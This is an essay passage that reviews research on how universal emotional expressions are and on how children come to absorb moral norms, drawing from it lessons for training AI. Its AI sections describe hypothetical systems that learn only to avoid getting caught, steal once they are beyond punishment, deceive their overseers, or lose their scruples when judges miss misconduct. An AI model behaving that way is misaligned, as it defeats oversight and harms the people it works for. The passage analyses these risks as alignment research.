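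In some of these studies, participants heard a short story, such as one about a man looking at something that smells bad, and chose the matching face from two or three. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) argue in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* that the stories gave participants too much help. They found only six published experiments that compared Westerners with people who had little contact with the West. Those that supplied emotion words or stories produced strong evidence of universal recognition, while two that let people describe the faces freely did not.

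Researchers asked Himba herders in remote north-western Namibia and visitors at a science museum in Boston to sort 36 photographs into piles so that everyone pictured in a pile felt the same thing. The photographs showed six people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half of the participants first heard a list of words for the six categories.

Without the words, the Himba tended to group the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed "fear" faces together, but they didn't separate scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. When naming their piles, Americans used between four and five emotion words on average, such as "sadness", while the Himba used fewer than one and more often described actions, such as laughing or looking at something. The researchers also scored how consistently people kept faces from the same category together. The Himba scored about 50% and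 the Americans 67%.

The Americans also made mistakes without the list, mixing sad faces with disgusted ones. Hearing the words largely cleared up this confusion, but the list helped the Himba less. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) also found little evidence of universal emotion perception in two studies with the Hadza, who had taken part in the ultimatum game experiments.

Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea often see anger or threat in the gasping, wide-eyed face that Westerners associate with fear. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked 36 Trobriand adolescents to point to the face of someone who felt a given emotion. All chose the smile for happiness, and 53% chose the pout for sadness. For anger, 56% chose the gasp and only 6% chose the scowl. Another 36 adolescents matched the faces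 to intentions, and 69% chose the gasp for a threat.

The researchers hadn't expected this, so they ran a second study with a male face instead of a female one and a story instead of emotion words. They asked 58 other Trobriand adolescents and 58 Spanish ones which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasp and 16% the scowl. The Spaniards chose the scowl most often, at 47%. Crivelli and colleagues point out that Maori dancers in New Zealand use a similar wide-eyed face, with the tongue out, to intimidate an audience.

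These studies used still photographs of strangers posing, and the Trobriand ones used white faces. A person might fail to recognise a stranger's posed disgust but recognise it at once on a brother's face. More importantly, the studies tested how people read expressions, not what they feel. The Trobriand adolescents understood what a threat was and largely agreed on how it looks, so the result is consistent with their feeling the same anger as other people but showing it differently. Gendron and colleagues likewise show only that many Himba don't sort photographs by disgust, not that they don't feel it.

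### Expressions in everyday life

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) avoids the problem of posed photographs by analysing 6 million ordinary videos from 144 countries. Human raters first labelled the expressions in 186,744 short clips, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. A neural network learned from their labels to recognise 16 kinds of expression, and a second network identified what was happening in each video, such as a wedding or a sporting event.

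The researchers then calculated how strongly each expression went with each context in 12 regions of the world. Expressions that people call amusement went with practical jokes, awe with fireworks and triumph with sport. About 70% of these associations were common to all the regions. The second network might have used people's faces to work out the context, which would have made the result circular. The team therefore repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos, using only titles and descriptions to identify the context, and got similar results.

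The raters were all English speakers in India, and they chose from a list of emotion words. If they tended to label a certain face "triumph", the network learned to label it that way in every country. This makes the labels questionable, but a consistent bias wouldn't by itself make the same movements appear in the same situations around the world. A more serious limitation is that people who upload videos also watch them, so they may have learned some of their expressions from one another. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, note that neighbouring regions generally had more similar associations than distant ones, and suggest that the spread of culture may play a part.

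Cowen told Scientific American that the team did not claim to infer what anyone felt. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) gives better evidence about feelings because its participants reported theirs. It analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. People reported similar experiences in all three places, and their faces predicted at least 12 kinds of feeling. Many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the West but accompanied similar feelings.

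*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) found facial expressions for 12 emotion concepts, including anger, fear and disgust, that people in six countries categorised alike. *The expression of awe* (2026) drew on a study in which students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States imagined suddenly coming upon a huge waterfall. Their expressions overlapped in 63% of their elements, including raised eyebrows and an open mouth. These results suggest a substantial common core with local variation. They don't contradict the Himba and Trobriand findings, because most of the participants lived in large, connected societies, and the Himba and Trobriand findings come from people outside such societies.

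### Emotions as learned concepts

Faces are an unreliable guide to feelings even within one society. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but that the same emotion often looks different from one person or situation to the next. The same expression can also mean different things, as when people scowl in concentration. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021), actors portrayed 13 kinds of emotion in response to detailed scenarios, and only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and distinctive expressions.

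The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the 2019 review and worked on the Himba study, explains this variety with a theory of constructed emotion. On this theory, people interpret general feelings, which are pleasant or unpleasant and calm or agitated, using concepts learned from their language, their culture and their own lives. They don't inherit a separate mechanism for anger. A person who has learned the concept of anger can experience a racing heart and a blocked goal as anger, while someone with different concepts might experience much the same bodily state as something else.

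In the case of the low offer, this theory makes it harder to separate an emotion from its trigger. Laura learned what counts as an insult as part of learning what anger is. If a villager's stomach tightens at the same offer, but her culture has taught her to think of the offer as bad luck, she may feel disappointed, and she may have no ready-made anger that a different trigger would set off.

Gendron and colleagues still expect emotions to be alike across cultures where people face similar situations and act in similar ways, and theft and bereavement happen everywhere. Surveys like the shame study therefore can't easily test their theory, because both sides predict a good deal of agreement. A better test would be to find people who have no concept of an emotion and see whether its parts still occur together. If people with no word or idea for shame still hid, withdrew and tried to appease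 others when exposed, that would favour an inherited mechanism.

If Barrett is right, anger and shame are not complex adaptations in the way that wings are, and the early argument used the wrong examples of inborn machinery. But a more general form of the equipment claim would still hold, because people would still need bodies that make some things feel good and others bad, and the ability to build concepts out of those feelings.

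### Harm by accident and harm on purpose

Cultures may also disagree about which features of an act matter. Most Westerners are angrier at someone who hits them on purpose than at someone who trips and falls into them. If people elsewhere judge mainly by the damage, different acts will make them indignant, even if everyone agrees that hitting is wrong.

The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, with 322 people in ten societies. Participants heard stories in which someone struck a person, poisoned a well, took another's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate or the person had a motive, and in others it was an accident or the person had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what it would do to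 the person's reputation.

Overall, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by about five. For example, if half of the listeners would call an accidental act at least "bad", about 83% would say so of a deliberate one. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. It was not statistically significant among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Yasawa lies in a part of the Pacific where anthropologists have described norms against speculating about other people's minds.

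Intent also mattered much more for some acts than others, multiplying the odds of a harsher judgment by 20 for theft but only 1.5 for the food taboo. Comparisons within a society are less certain, because each society had only about 32 participants, and about 16 of them heard each version of a given story, high-intent or low-intent.

Participants in all ten societies, including Yasawa, were much more lenient towards someone who hit an attacker in self-defence or struck a person to get at a bucket and put out a fire. No society was more lenient towards an attacker who sincerely believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy. Insanity and honest mistakes made judgements much more lenient in Los Angeles but no more lenient in Yasawa.

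The Yasawans' leniency towards self-defence shows that they take reasons into account, so their other answers probably don't mean that they can't understand intentions. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a similar case in Madagascar. People there believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they understand that the couple didn't mean it. Astuti and Bloch argue that these people are considering both who is to blame and what would become of a society in which such things happened.

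Westerners also sometimes set intentions aside, for example when they fine a driver who didn't notice the speed limit. People in all the societies in the 2016 study seem able to consider intentions, while local norms influence when they do so. Clark Barrett and colleagues leave open whether people learn these differences from one another or whether local conditions evoke them.

### What remains of the early claim

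Smiling goes with happiness in every society considered here, and many facial expressions occur in similar situations across much of the world. But it is not literally true that people in every culture show the same emotions with the same facial expressions. The Trobriand Islanders are a counterexample, at least for anger and fear.

This weakens the argument about shared emotional machinery less than it might seem to. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) argues that an evolved emotion need not have a universal expression, a requirement that Ekman's generation often imposed, because showing an emotion only sometimes does more good than harm. It may help to show a child that a snake is frightening, but someone who envies a rival may do better to hide the envy. Envy, jealousy and regret seem to have no distinctive facial expression, and pride and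 shame show mainly in the body.

The research on facial expressions also provides little evidence about the emotions that matter most for kindness. Guilt, shame and sympathy are not among Ekman's six emotions, nor among the 12 concepts whose expressions people in six countries categorised alike. The 15-community study is good evidence that the link between shame and other people's contempt is very widespread. There is no comparable evidence here for guilt or sympathy, so the claim that all humans share them is plausible but largely untested by this research.

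## What a learner needs in order to absorb a culture's morals

Guilt and shame help people keep norms when nobody is watching, but children aren't born knowing what to feel guilty about. The norms of the people around them somehow have to become connected to their own motives. Nettle argues that evolved mechanisms make people open to culture, and hardly anyone in this debate disagrees. The dispute is over what those mechanisms are and how much content is built into them.

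Suppose five-year-old Nora takes a biscuit her father told her to leave alone, and he catches and scolds her. She could learn that she shouldn't steal, or only that she shouldn't get caught stealing. Her father can scold her only for thefts he discovers, so a hundred scoldings would fit both lessons equally well. Yet most people grow up with some reluctance to steal even when they could get away with it.

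Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed a worry about AI in an online chat that they later published. In the scenario they describe, developers will reward a young system for not stealing, and it will learn not to get caught by anyone who can punish it. Once it is too powerful to punish, it will steal whenever it likes. Alexander asked Yudkowsky why an AI would learn this lesson when most children learn not to steal.

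### A kit of inherited parts

Yudkowsky answers that children come with a "prespecified parts list". When parents treat a child in certain ways, her brain puts these parts together into something close to her parents' morality. This is the fur coat argument again, but the conversation is clearer about what the genes supply. They supply something more like a language, in which a person's morals and other things can be written, than finished morals.

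He sketches how one of the parts might have evolved. Brains already predicted what other people would do by simulating them. Someone who wants to be owed favours needs to know what others would like, and she can find out by noticing what she feels when she imagines being them. A few simple extra circuits would make her actually feel some of what she imagines, so that she winces when somebody else drops a rock on his foot. Nora might then feel a little of her brother's disappointment when he finds the biscuits gone.

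Yudkowsky thinks evolution didn't add the words "unless nobody will know" for the same reason it gave people feelings about rotten food instead of a desire to leave as many descendants as possible. Our ancestors couldn't work out the distant consequences of their actions, and a dislike of something specific evolves more easily. He adds that people may have an imperfect version of the exception, because children test what they can get away with.

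The innate equipment a learner needs has to fit in the genome, and Yudkowsky estimates how much room there is. The genome has about 3 billion positions, each holding one of four chemical letters. Each letter takes 2 bits, so the whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. He supposes that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the remaining 75 megabytes, or 7.5 megabytes, specifies the brain's wiring.

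An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. The wiring instructions take up 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits, so there are well over a million connections for every bit. Nearly all the detail in an adult's brain must therefore arise as the brain grows and learns.

Both percentages are round guesses, and the estimate is easy to over-interpret. A short computer program can draw a very intricate pattern, and genes can rely on things that every child will encounter, such as gravity and other people. 7.5 megabytes can also store the text of about a dozen novels. Genes have room for a specialised mechanism that learns norms, though not for an encyclopedia of the world's norms.

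Alexander wasn't sure that Nora needs any special parts. Perhaps she tries both rules, but at five she isn't clever enough for the cunning one to work. Suppose a biscuit is worth 1 point to her and a scolding loses her 3. She steals only when she thinks she is safe, but her father still catches her half the time. Each attempt earns her an average of 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 points, so she does better by never stealing and settles into that habit. By fifteen, she might be caught only once in ten attempts. Stealing would then earn her an average of 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7 points, but she never finds this out because she has stopped trying.

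Yudkowsky agreed that a child could learn in this way never to press a red button, and so never discover that it is safe if she also presses a blue one. He didn't think this explained the norm against theft, where he considered it obvious that people have built-in machinery. His main evidence, apart from the failure of Soviet education, was a puzzle, the Wason selection task.

In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to check that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. In another version, each card stands for a customer in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18. Most people see that they need to check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.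 The logic is the same, but people do much better when they are looking for someone who has broken a social rule. According to Yudkowsky, the usual explanation is that people have built-in cheater detectors.

People may reason better about permissions than about which cards have vowels on the back simply because they have had more practice. A child hears about permissions all day and hardly ever hears about such cards. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn from others how to reason about what is allowed and required (Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*). She cites evidence that children in Western samples use more words like "must" and "should" if their parents do, and that teenagers reason about moral dilemmas in a more developed way if they have better conversations about them with parents and friends. These are correlations, and parents give their children genes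 as well as conversation, so they don't settle whether this reasoning is learned.

Even if a cheater detector were proven to exist, it wouldn't explain why Nora leaves the biscuits alone. It would help her spot other people's thefts and help them spot hers. She would have more reason to avoid getting caught, but that wouldn't make her honest when she is alone in the kitchen.

### An evolved psychology for norms

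In *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* (2011), Chudek and Henrich, anthropologists who study cultural evolution, give a more detailed account of what learners inherit. They propose that people have an evolved "norm-psychology", a set of mechanisms for working out what the local norms are, remembering them, following them and enforcing them. This is close to the pair of innate mechanisms that Kelly and Stich defend, but Chudek and Henrich also explain how these mechanisms could have evolved.

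On their account, it began when our ancestors came to depend on knowledge that built up over generations. People who live this way gain a lot by doing what their neighbours do, such as gathering in the same place each season or making the same gesture when they see a viper. Groups then began to enforce shared behaviour through reputation and punishment. In mathematical models, these pressures can sustain almost any costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits anyone. This would explain why societies maintain harmful customs, such as deforming infants' skulls, as well as helpful ones. Groups with more cooperative norms tended to outcompete other groups, so those norms spread.

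In such a world, natural selection favours people who quickly identify the norms and stick to them. Chudek and Henrich think it also favours people who come to want to follow the norms for their own sake, because this protects them from short-term temptation and from miscalculating. Someone who works out before each theft whether she will get away with it will sometimes be wrong, and one mistake can ruin her reputation. The logic is much like that of Alexander's story, in which a child learns from her own mistakes not to steal, except that here the reluctance comes from genes shaped by the mistakes of countless ancestors.

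Chudek and Henrich cite evidence that young children infer a rule after seeing somebody do something once, and object when others do it differently. Children also copy steps that serve no purpose, while chimpanzees leave those steps out. Brain imaging studies of adults have found that cooperating and punishing in line with local norms activates the same reward circuits as receiving money, and that breaking a promise engages regions that override automatic responses. Chudek and Henrich conclude that people can follow a norm they have acquired without thinking, but have to think to break it.

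If so, an adult Nora would leave other people's things alone without effort. But the imaging studies don't show that she inherited a mechanism specifically for norms. Money activates the same circuits, even though nobody inherits a mechanism for valuing banknotes. People learn to value them, and they could learn to value following norms too.

Norm psychology is still one of the main hypotheses in the field, and Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) discuss it in their review of how human cooperation evolved.

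### What genes can and cannot point to

Any theory in which genes make people averse to stealing has to explain how genes could link a bad feeling to the concept of stealing. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised this difficulty in 2022. Children aren't born with the concept. They have to learn about owners, permission and taking things, and the brain cells that end up storing the concept won't be exactly the same in any two children. A child's genes are fixed before any of this learning happens, so they can't contain an instruction to connect those particular cells to a bad feeling.

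AI developers have the same problem. An engineer who wants an AI to care about trees can't write a program before training that finds the AI's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where in the network that concept will form.

However, genes can attach feelings to the senses, because the wiring from the eyes, tongue and skin is much the same in everyone. They can make sugar pleasant and burns painful, and perhaps make a baby's face appealing. Turner concluded that people's values must grow out of fairly simple inherited circuits like these. He pointed out that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently from those of sighted people. If a circuit made people care about others by checking a fixed place in the brain for thoughts about people, it would probably check the wrong place in someone born blind. Turner eventually estimated about a 3% chance that genes reach several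 such concepts directly.

That seems too confident, because evolution has ways around the problem. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother, and then learns to recognise her. Its genes supply a crude detector, not a picture of her, and the detector is right often enough to get the learning started. An inborn reaction to an angry face or voice could likewise start a child learning norms, by directing her attention to whatever makes people in her society angry.

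Turner and Quintin Pope developed the argument into what they call shard theory. In this theory, a person's values are a collection of learned tendencies, or shards, each active in certain situations. Simple inborn rewards shape them. When Nora's father scolds her, the unpleasant feeling weakens whatever thoughts led her to the biscuit tin. If she was thinking about the biscuit and not about being caught, as may happen with a small child, she will come to dislike the idea of taking biscuits. When she is later old enough to plan a perfect theft, that dislike will already count against the plan.

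### The objection from behaviour genetics

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. He cited a 2015 analysis that combined twin studies of 17,804 traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation in a trait, and growing up in the same family typically accounted for almost none. Political values are also about 40% heritable, and researchers have found genetic influences on attitudes to dishonesty and on white-collar crime. Many of these genetic influences get stronger with age, whereas Miller thought shard theory implied they should fade as experience accumulates.

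Miller also thought that Turner's argument proved too much, because the same reasoning would imply that no complex organ could have evolved. Genes can build a heart without starting from a finished one.

Shard theory's defenders replied that the theory is about how genes influence values, not how much, and that they would have guessed a figure of around 50% themselves. This is a good reply to the twin studies. Suppose Nora inherited a greater sensitivity to disapproval than her friend Ada, so scoldings upset her more. Nora may well grow up more honest. A twin study would find that honesty is heritable, even though neither girl inherited any idea of stealing. As with the Swedish twins, the small effect of the family doesn't show that people don't learn norms.

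The increase with age isn't much of a problem for the theory. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested in the same discussion that people take time to find the ways of living that suit their inborn rewards. For example, a child who would love to argue about politics must first be exposed to it.

The comparison with the heart doesn't work, because a heart develops in the same place in everyone without any learning. But Miller was right that the theory makes little use of what evolution would have favoured. A list of simple rewards that includes sugar and pain but nothing about other people can't easily explain why children care so much about what their parents think.

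### Wanting to be approved of

Byrnes tries to fill this gap with a few inborn social drives, the most important of which he calls "Approval Reward" (Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*). He thinks of the brain as a learning system with a reward function that makes pain bad, food good when one is hungry, and dozens of other things good or bad. Approval Reward is the part of this function that makes it pleasant when someone paying attention to us seems happy, and unpleasant when they seem unhappy. It is strongest with people we like or admire.

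So far, this would teach Nora only to avoid her father's frown. The reward must then spread from real encounters to imagined ones. When she is alone in the kitchen and thinks of taking a biscuit, she pictures her father's face and feels bad at once, even though nobody has caught her. If she walks away, she can picture him pleased, which feels good. After enough of this, she takes pride in being someone who doesn't steal. Byrnes thinks most people get small doses of imagined approval thousands of times a day, usually without noticing.

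Nora may know that her father is at work and will never find out, but knowing this doesn't remove the feeling right away. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. A person can be certain that the spider can't get out and still be anxious.

Byrnes answers Alexander's puzzle by contrasting people with a robot. Suppose an engineer secretly watches a robot and presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. Byrnes argues that the robot would develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules", rather than pride in following them, and would have no objection to deceiving her. The engineer can reward only what she sees the robot do, whereas Approval Reward depends on what a person is thinking, so it still affects Nora when she closes the kitchen door.

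In this theory, people want to absorb a culture because the people they admire belong to it. They don't adopt every norm they meet. Byrnes points out that thirteen-year-olds eagerly copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, which would be odd if children simply picked up the most common behaviour around them. The drive therefore has no moral content of its own, and if Nora's idols are shoplifters, it will make her proud of shoplifting.

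One reader accepted that Approval Reward would make people follow norms but didn't see why it would make them punish others. Punishing a liar impresses people only if they already see punishment as a sign that someone values honesty, which leaves open how the practice began. Byrnes suggested it started with ordinary conflicts. If two sisters want different dinners, each makes the other's evening worse, and they get angry. Everyone learns that people get angry about things they think are bad. After that, a person can show her friends that she cares about honesty by getting angry at a liar. The proposal is reasonable, though Byrnes hadn't worked out every step.

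The biology is more speculative. Byrnes attributes the drive to small groups of cells deep in the brain, mostly in the hypothalamus, but nobody has identified them. People do seem to care about approval, but that alone doesn't show that they have a separate inborn drive for it. A baby could learn to value its parents' smiles because they come with food, warmth and comfort from the first day of life.

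### Learning that isn't specifically for norms

Heyes thinks people can absorb a culture's morals mostly through kinds of learning they share with other animals. On her account, genes contribute a modest "starter kit" that isn't specifically for norms. It includes a tendency to attend to faces and voices, a greater sensitivity to social rewards and a better memory.

Her example of how a rule becomes a motive is a Victorian child who learns to stand whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child stands because people smile at her when she does. The sensation of standing up accompanies the smiles so often that it becomes pleasant itself, and eventually she stands because she likes doing it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and it happens in rats as well as people. Nora might come to enjoy asking for a biscuit before taking one in the same way.

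Animals usually lose interest in a learned reward once it stops leading to anything they want, so Nora's good habits might not last for decades after her father stopped smiling at them. Heyes's account has a second stage that might explain how they persist. In middle childhood, children begin to understand that other people expect things of them, and adults' comments teach them to think in terms of rules. They also learn to interpret vague good and bad feelings as pride, guilt or indignation, much as Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of emotion proposes. Nora now interprets the unease she feels after taking a biscuit as guilt, and she punishes herself with it. Heyes calls this way of thinking about norms a "cognitive gadget", meaning a mental skill that, like reading, each generation learns from the one before.

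She also uses reading to answer the argument that norms are too important and widespread to depend on learning. Reading is very important in many societies, and nobody has genes for it. Norms might exist in every society because every society has to solve the same problems of cooperation. The fact that children pick up norms early is weak evidence against learning unless the norms appear before children have had a chance to learn them, and children get that chance early because adults constantly reveal their attitudes through tone of voice and passing remarks.

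Heyes also reinterprets the experiments in which young children protest. In a typical one, a child watches an adult move an object, and then a puppet moves it differently. The child says "No!" or "Stop!" Chudek and Henrich think the child has inferred a rule. Heyes suggests that the child finds the puppet's action unpleasant because it is unfamiliar, unlike the adult's action a moment earlier, and has learned that "No!" is a good way to change what others do. She proposes letting children get used to both actions beforehand, or rewarding them for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If familiarity and reward explain the protests, the protests should weaken in the first case and reverse in the second. Until someone runs these experiments, the protests are not evidence for one theory over the other.

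Some results do fit her account better. In one study, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it wasn't allowed. If natural selection had built a mechanism for detecting rules, children shouldn't so easily mistake a common taste for one. Heyes also cites studies of everyday behaviour in Western populations, in which people who weren't being watched seldom gave anything up to punish a wrong done to somebody else. The onlookers who gave up money to punish in economic games may partly have wanted to impress the experimenter. That would count against a strong inborn urge to punish, but Byrnes would expect it too.

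Her critics reply that a useful gadget would soon become inborn, because if children who learned norms faster did better, genes that helped them do so would spread. Heyes answers with research on fear. People learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers. She argues that although this looks like inherited knowledge about snakes, genes only draw people's attention to snakes, and the learning itself works the same way for both. For instance, people lose a learned fear of snakes as fast as a learned fear of flowers. Her account also fits Turner's view that genes can influence the senses more easily than they can influence learned concepts.

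The philosopher Shaun Nichols, whose work Heyes discusses, has studied how a general learner could arrive at the right moral rule from only a few examples. His models use Bayesian inference, in which a learner favours the rule that makes the examples most likely. Suppose Nora is choosing between a narrow rule, that she mustn't take biscuits, and a broad one, that she mustn't let biscuits go missing. The broad rule would also forbid her to stand by while her brother takes one. Assume that half of the situations it covers are of this kind. Nora then hears about five offences, all of which involve taking. This would be certain under the narrow rule, but under the broad rule it would have a probability of 0.5 to the fifth power, or 1 in 32. If both rules seemed equally plausible to begin with, the narrow one is now 32 times as likely as the broad one. Nichols argues that such reasoning can explain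 why people tend to read moral rules as rules about what they do rather than about what happens.

The models assume that the learner already has concepts such as agent, intention and cause. They also explain only how Nora works out what the rule is. Her father's comments can even help her rule out "don't get caught". He may tell her that stealing is wrong even when nobody sees it, which would be a strange thing to say if the offence were getting caught. But she could understand him completely and still want the biscuit more than she wants to do right.

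Heyes and Byrnes disagree less than their terms make it seem. Heyes's account requires a learner who is unusually sensitive to social rewards, and Byrnes's requires one who cares about approval. If that sensitivity is inborn and strong enough for an imagined frown to hurt, they differ mainly over how specialised the circuit is.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a disorder that interferes with moral judgment and makes antisocial behaviour more likely. People with strong psychopathic traits often know what others consider wrong but feel little guilt about doing it. In Alexander's terms, a few people learn only not to get caught.

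Psychopaths are exposed to their culture's morals but don't acquire them, so absorbing morals must also depend on something in the learner.

It is harder to say what makes psychopaths different. Yudkowsky could say that they lack something a learner needs in order to absorb morals. Byrnes suspects that they have unusually low physical arousal, meaning that their hearts don't race and their palms don't sweat as much as other people's. He thinks this weakens all the social drives but not hunger or other appetites. A child like this could picture her father's frown and feel very little. Heyes cites evidence that psychopaths are worse at learning in general, even when it has nothing to do with morality, which suggests that moral learning depends on ordinary mechanisms.

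The evidence about general learning somewhat weakens the idea that psychopaths have a fault only in a special mechanism for norms. It doesn't clearly favour Heyes over Byrnes, because someone with low arousal might also learn less from other kinds of punishment. Researchers could test between their explanations by checking whether psychopaths learn normally from money and food but poorly from smiles and frowns, a gap that Byrnes's theory predicts but a general learning problem wouldn't explain.

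None of this shows that a machine needs whatever psychopaths lack. Someone who loses her sight can no longer read print, but reading doesn't require sight, because she can learn Braille.

### What the accounts imply for a machine

A model trained on human writing will learn that people disapprove of theft, including theft that nobody discovers. None of these theories gives a reason to doubt this, and the Bayesian models make it easy to understand. The theories differ about what the model will be disposed to do.

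Yudkowsky's theory gives the bleakest prediction. In humans, evolution slowly produced a small set of wiring instructions, and childhood filled in the rest by a different process. In an AI, one training process has to do both jobs, on a much larger network and without the bottleneck of a small genome. Alexander asked whether engineers could copy the human brain's structure and give the copy a child's experiences. Yudkowsky answered that those experiences aren't in a form that today's training methods could use. He expects that rewarding an AI for not stealing wouldn't produce a human aversion to stealing, and that getting one or even three of the steps right wouldn't be enough.

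Chudek and Henrich write about people, but if they are right that the wish to keep norms comes from a special inherited mechanism, a machine without a substitute for it should be able to describe a norm but have no reason of its own to follow it. Heyes's theory leaves more room for optimism. Human writing contains an immense amount of the commentary that she thinks teaches children to reason about norms, and a general learner could pick up the same skill from it. But children already have social rewards and feelings for the commentary to work on, and it isn't obvious that a model gets either from reading.

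The order of events matters in both shard theory and Alexander's story. Nora learns not to steal before she can plan a theft that nobody will notice. A language model learns in the opposite order. By the time developers start rewarding it for good behaviour, it has already read many stories about embezzlers, alibis and perfect crimes. The idea of not getting caught is available from the first reward, so the model is less likely than a five-year-old to learn the better lesson by accident. But it has also read about people who return lost wallets, and if the patterns it learned from those stories are active when it is rewarded, training could strengthen them instead.

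Byrnes's distinction between a reward button and Approval Reward corresponds to a difference between the two stages of building a language model. Pretraining makes the model imitate people who have Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks this is why language models behave to some extent as if they had it too, though he expects future AI of a different design to lack it. Rewards in post-training are more like the reward button because they usually depend on what the model produces. A model's reluctance to steal could therefore come mostly from the human writing it learned to predict, and later training could gradually weaken it if the judges sometimes reward a theft they fail to notice.

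## Inferring a group's values from its behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes people and infers which rewards would explain their behaviour, so an engineer doesn't have to supply the rewards. The University of Washington illustrates the difference with tennis. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot gets a reward whenever it scores a point, while in inverse reinforcement learning it watches professionals play and infers that they are trying to score. If this also works for generosity, a machine could learn a community's norms from how its members treat one another, without anyone having to write them down.

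### From choices to values

People don't always choose what they value most, because they get distracted, misjudge things and make mistakes. Researchers therefore usually assume only that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it. The standard formula is:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × Q(b)) over every available action b]

- P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a.
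- Q(a) is the value of that action to her, including the value of whatever she expects to follow from it.
- β (beta) is how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never makes a mistake.
- exp means that the number e, about 2.718, is raised to the power in the brackets. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Economists use the same formula to infer what consumers want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the two fields arrived at it separately. Developers of language models also use people's choices between two answers to infer what to reward, with a version of this formula.

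Suppose a player can give up 2 points so that her partner gains 5. Call the weight she places on each of her partner's points w, where 1 would mean that she values them as much as her own. Keeping her points changes nothing, so its value is 0. Giving has a value of −2 + 5w. With only two options and β set to 1, the formula simplifies to:

ln(P(give) ÷ P(keep)) = −2 + 5w

If people in her community give 27% of the time, the ratio is 0.27 ÷ 0.73, or 0.37, and its natural logarithm (ln) is about −1. So −2 + 5w = −1, and w is 0.2. They act as if a partner's point were worth a fifth as much as one of their own. If people in another community give half the time, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and w is 0.4.

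Real tasks involve long chains of actions and many things a person might value. The computer starts by guessing how much weight people give each of these things, calculates how somebody with those weights would behave, compares this with what people actually did, and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied this method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The model estimated how much the drivers disliked particular turns and types of road. On trips left out of its training data, its predicted routes matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route.

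### Onions for a stranger

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied the method to a difference between cultural groups. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as white and 110 as Latino. The team expected the Latino participants to be more generous, partly because two of its members had earlier found unusual generosity among young children raised in Latino American culture, according to Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*

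Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which a cook puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup, and delivers it for 10 points. A second cook worked in the other half of the kitchen and had to walk much further for onions. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this took time away from making soup. The second cook called for help every time it passed this counter empty-handed. Participants didn't know that the second cook was a computer program.

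In the first 60-second round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and white participants gave away 0.14. In the second round, participants worked on the harder side, half with a partner who shared onions and half with one who never did. They returned to the easier side for the third round. Those who had received help shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before.

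The researchers trained the AI agents only on play from the first round. They cut it into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her own pot or on the shared counter. She gave the onion away in 476 of them. One agent learned from the Latino participants' sequences and another from the white participants'. For comparison, a third learned only from sequences in which people shared and a fourth only from those in which they didn't.

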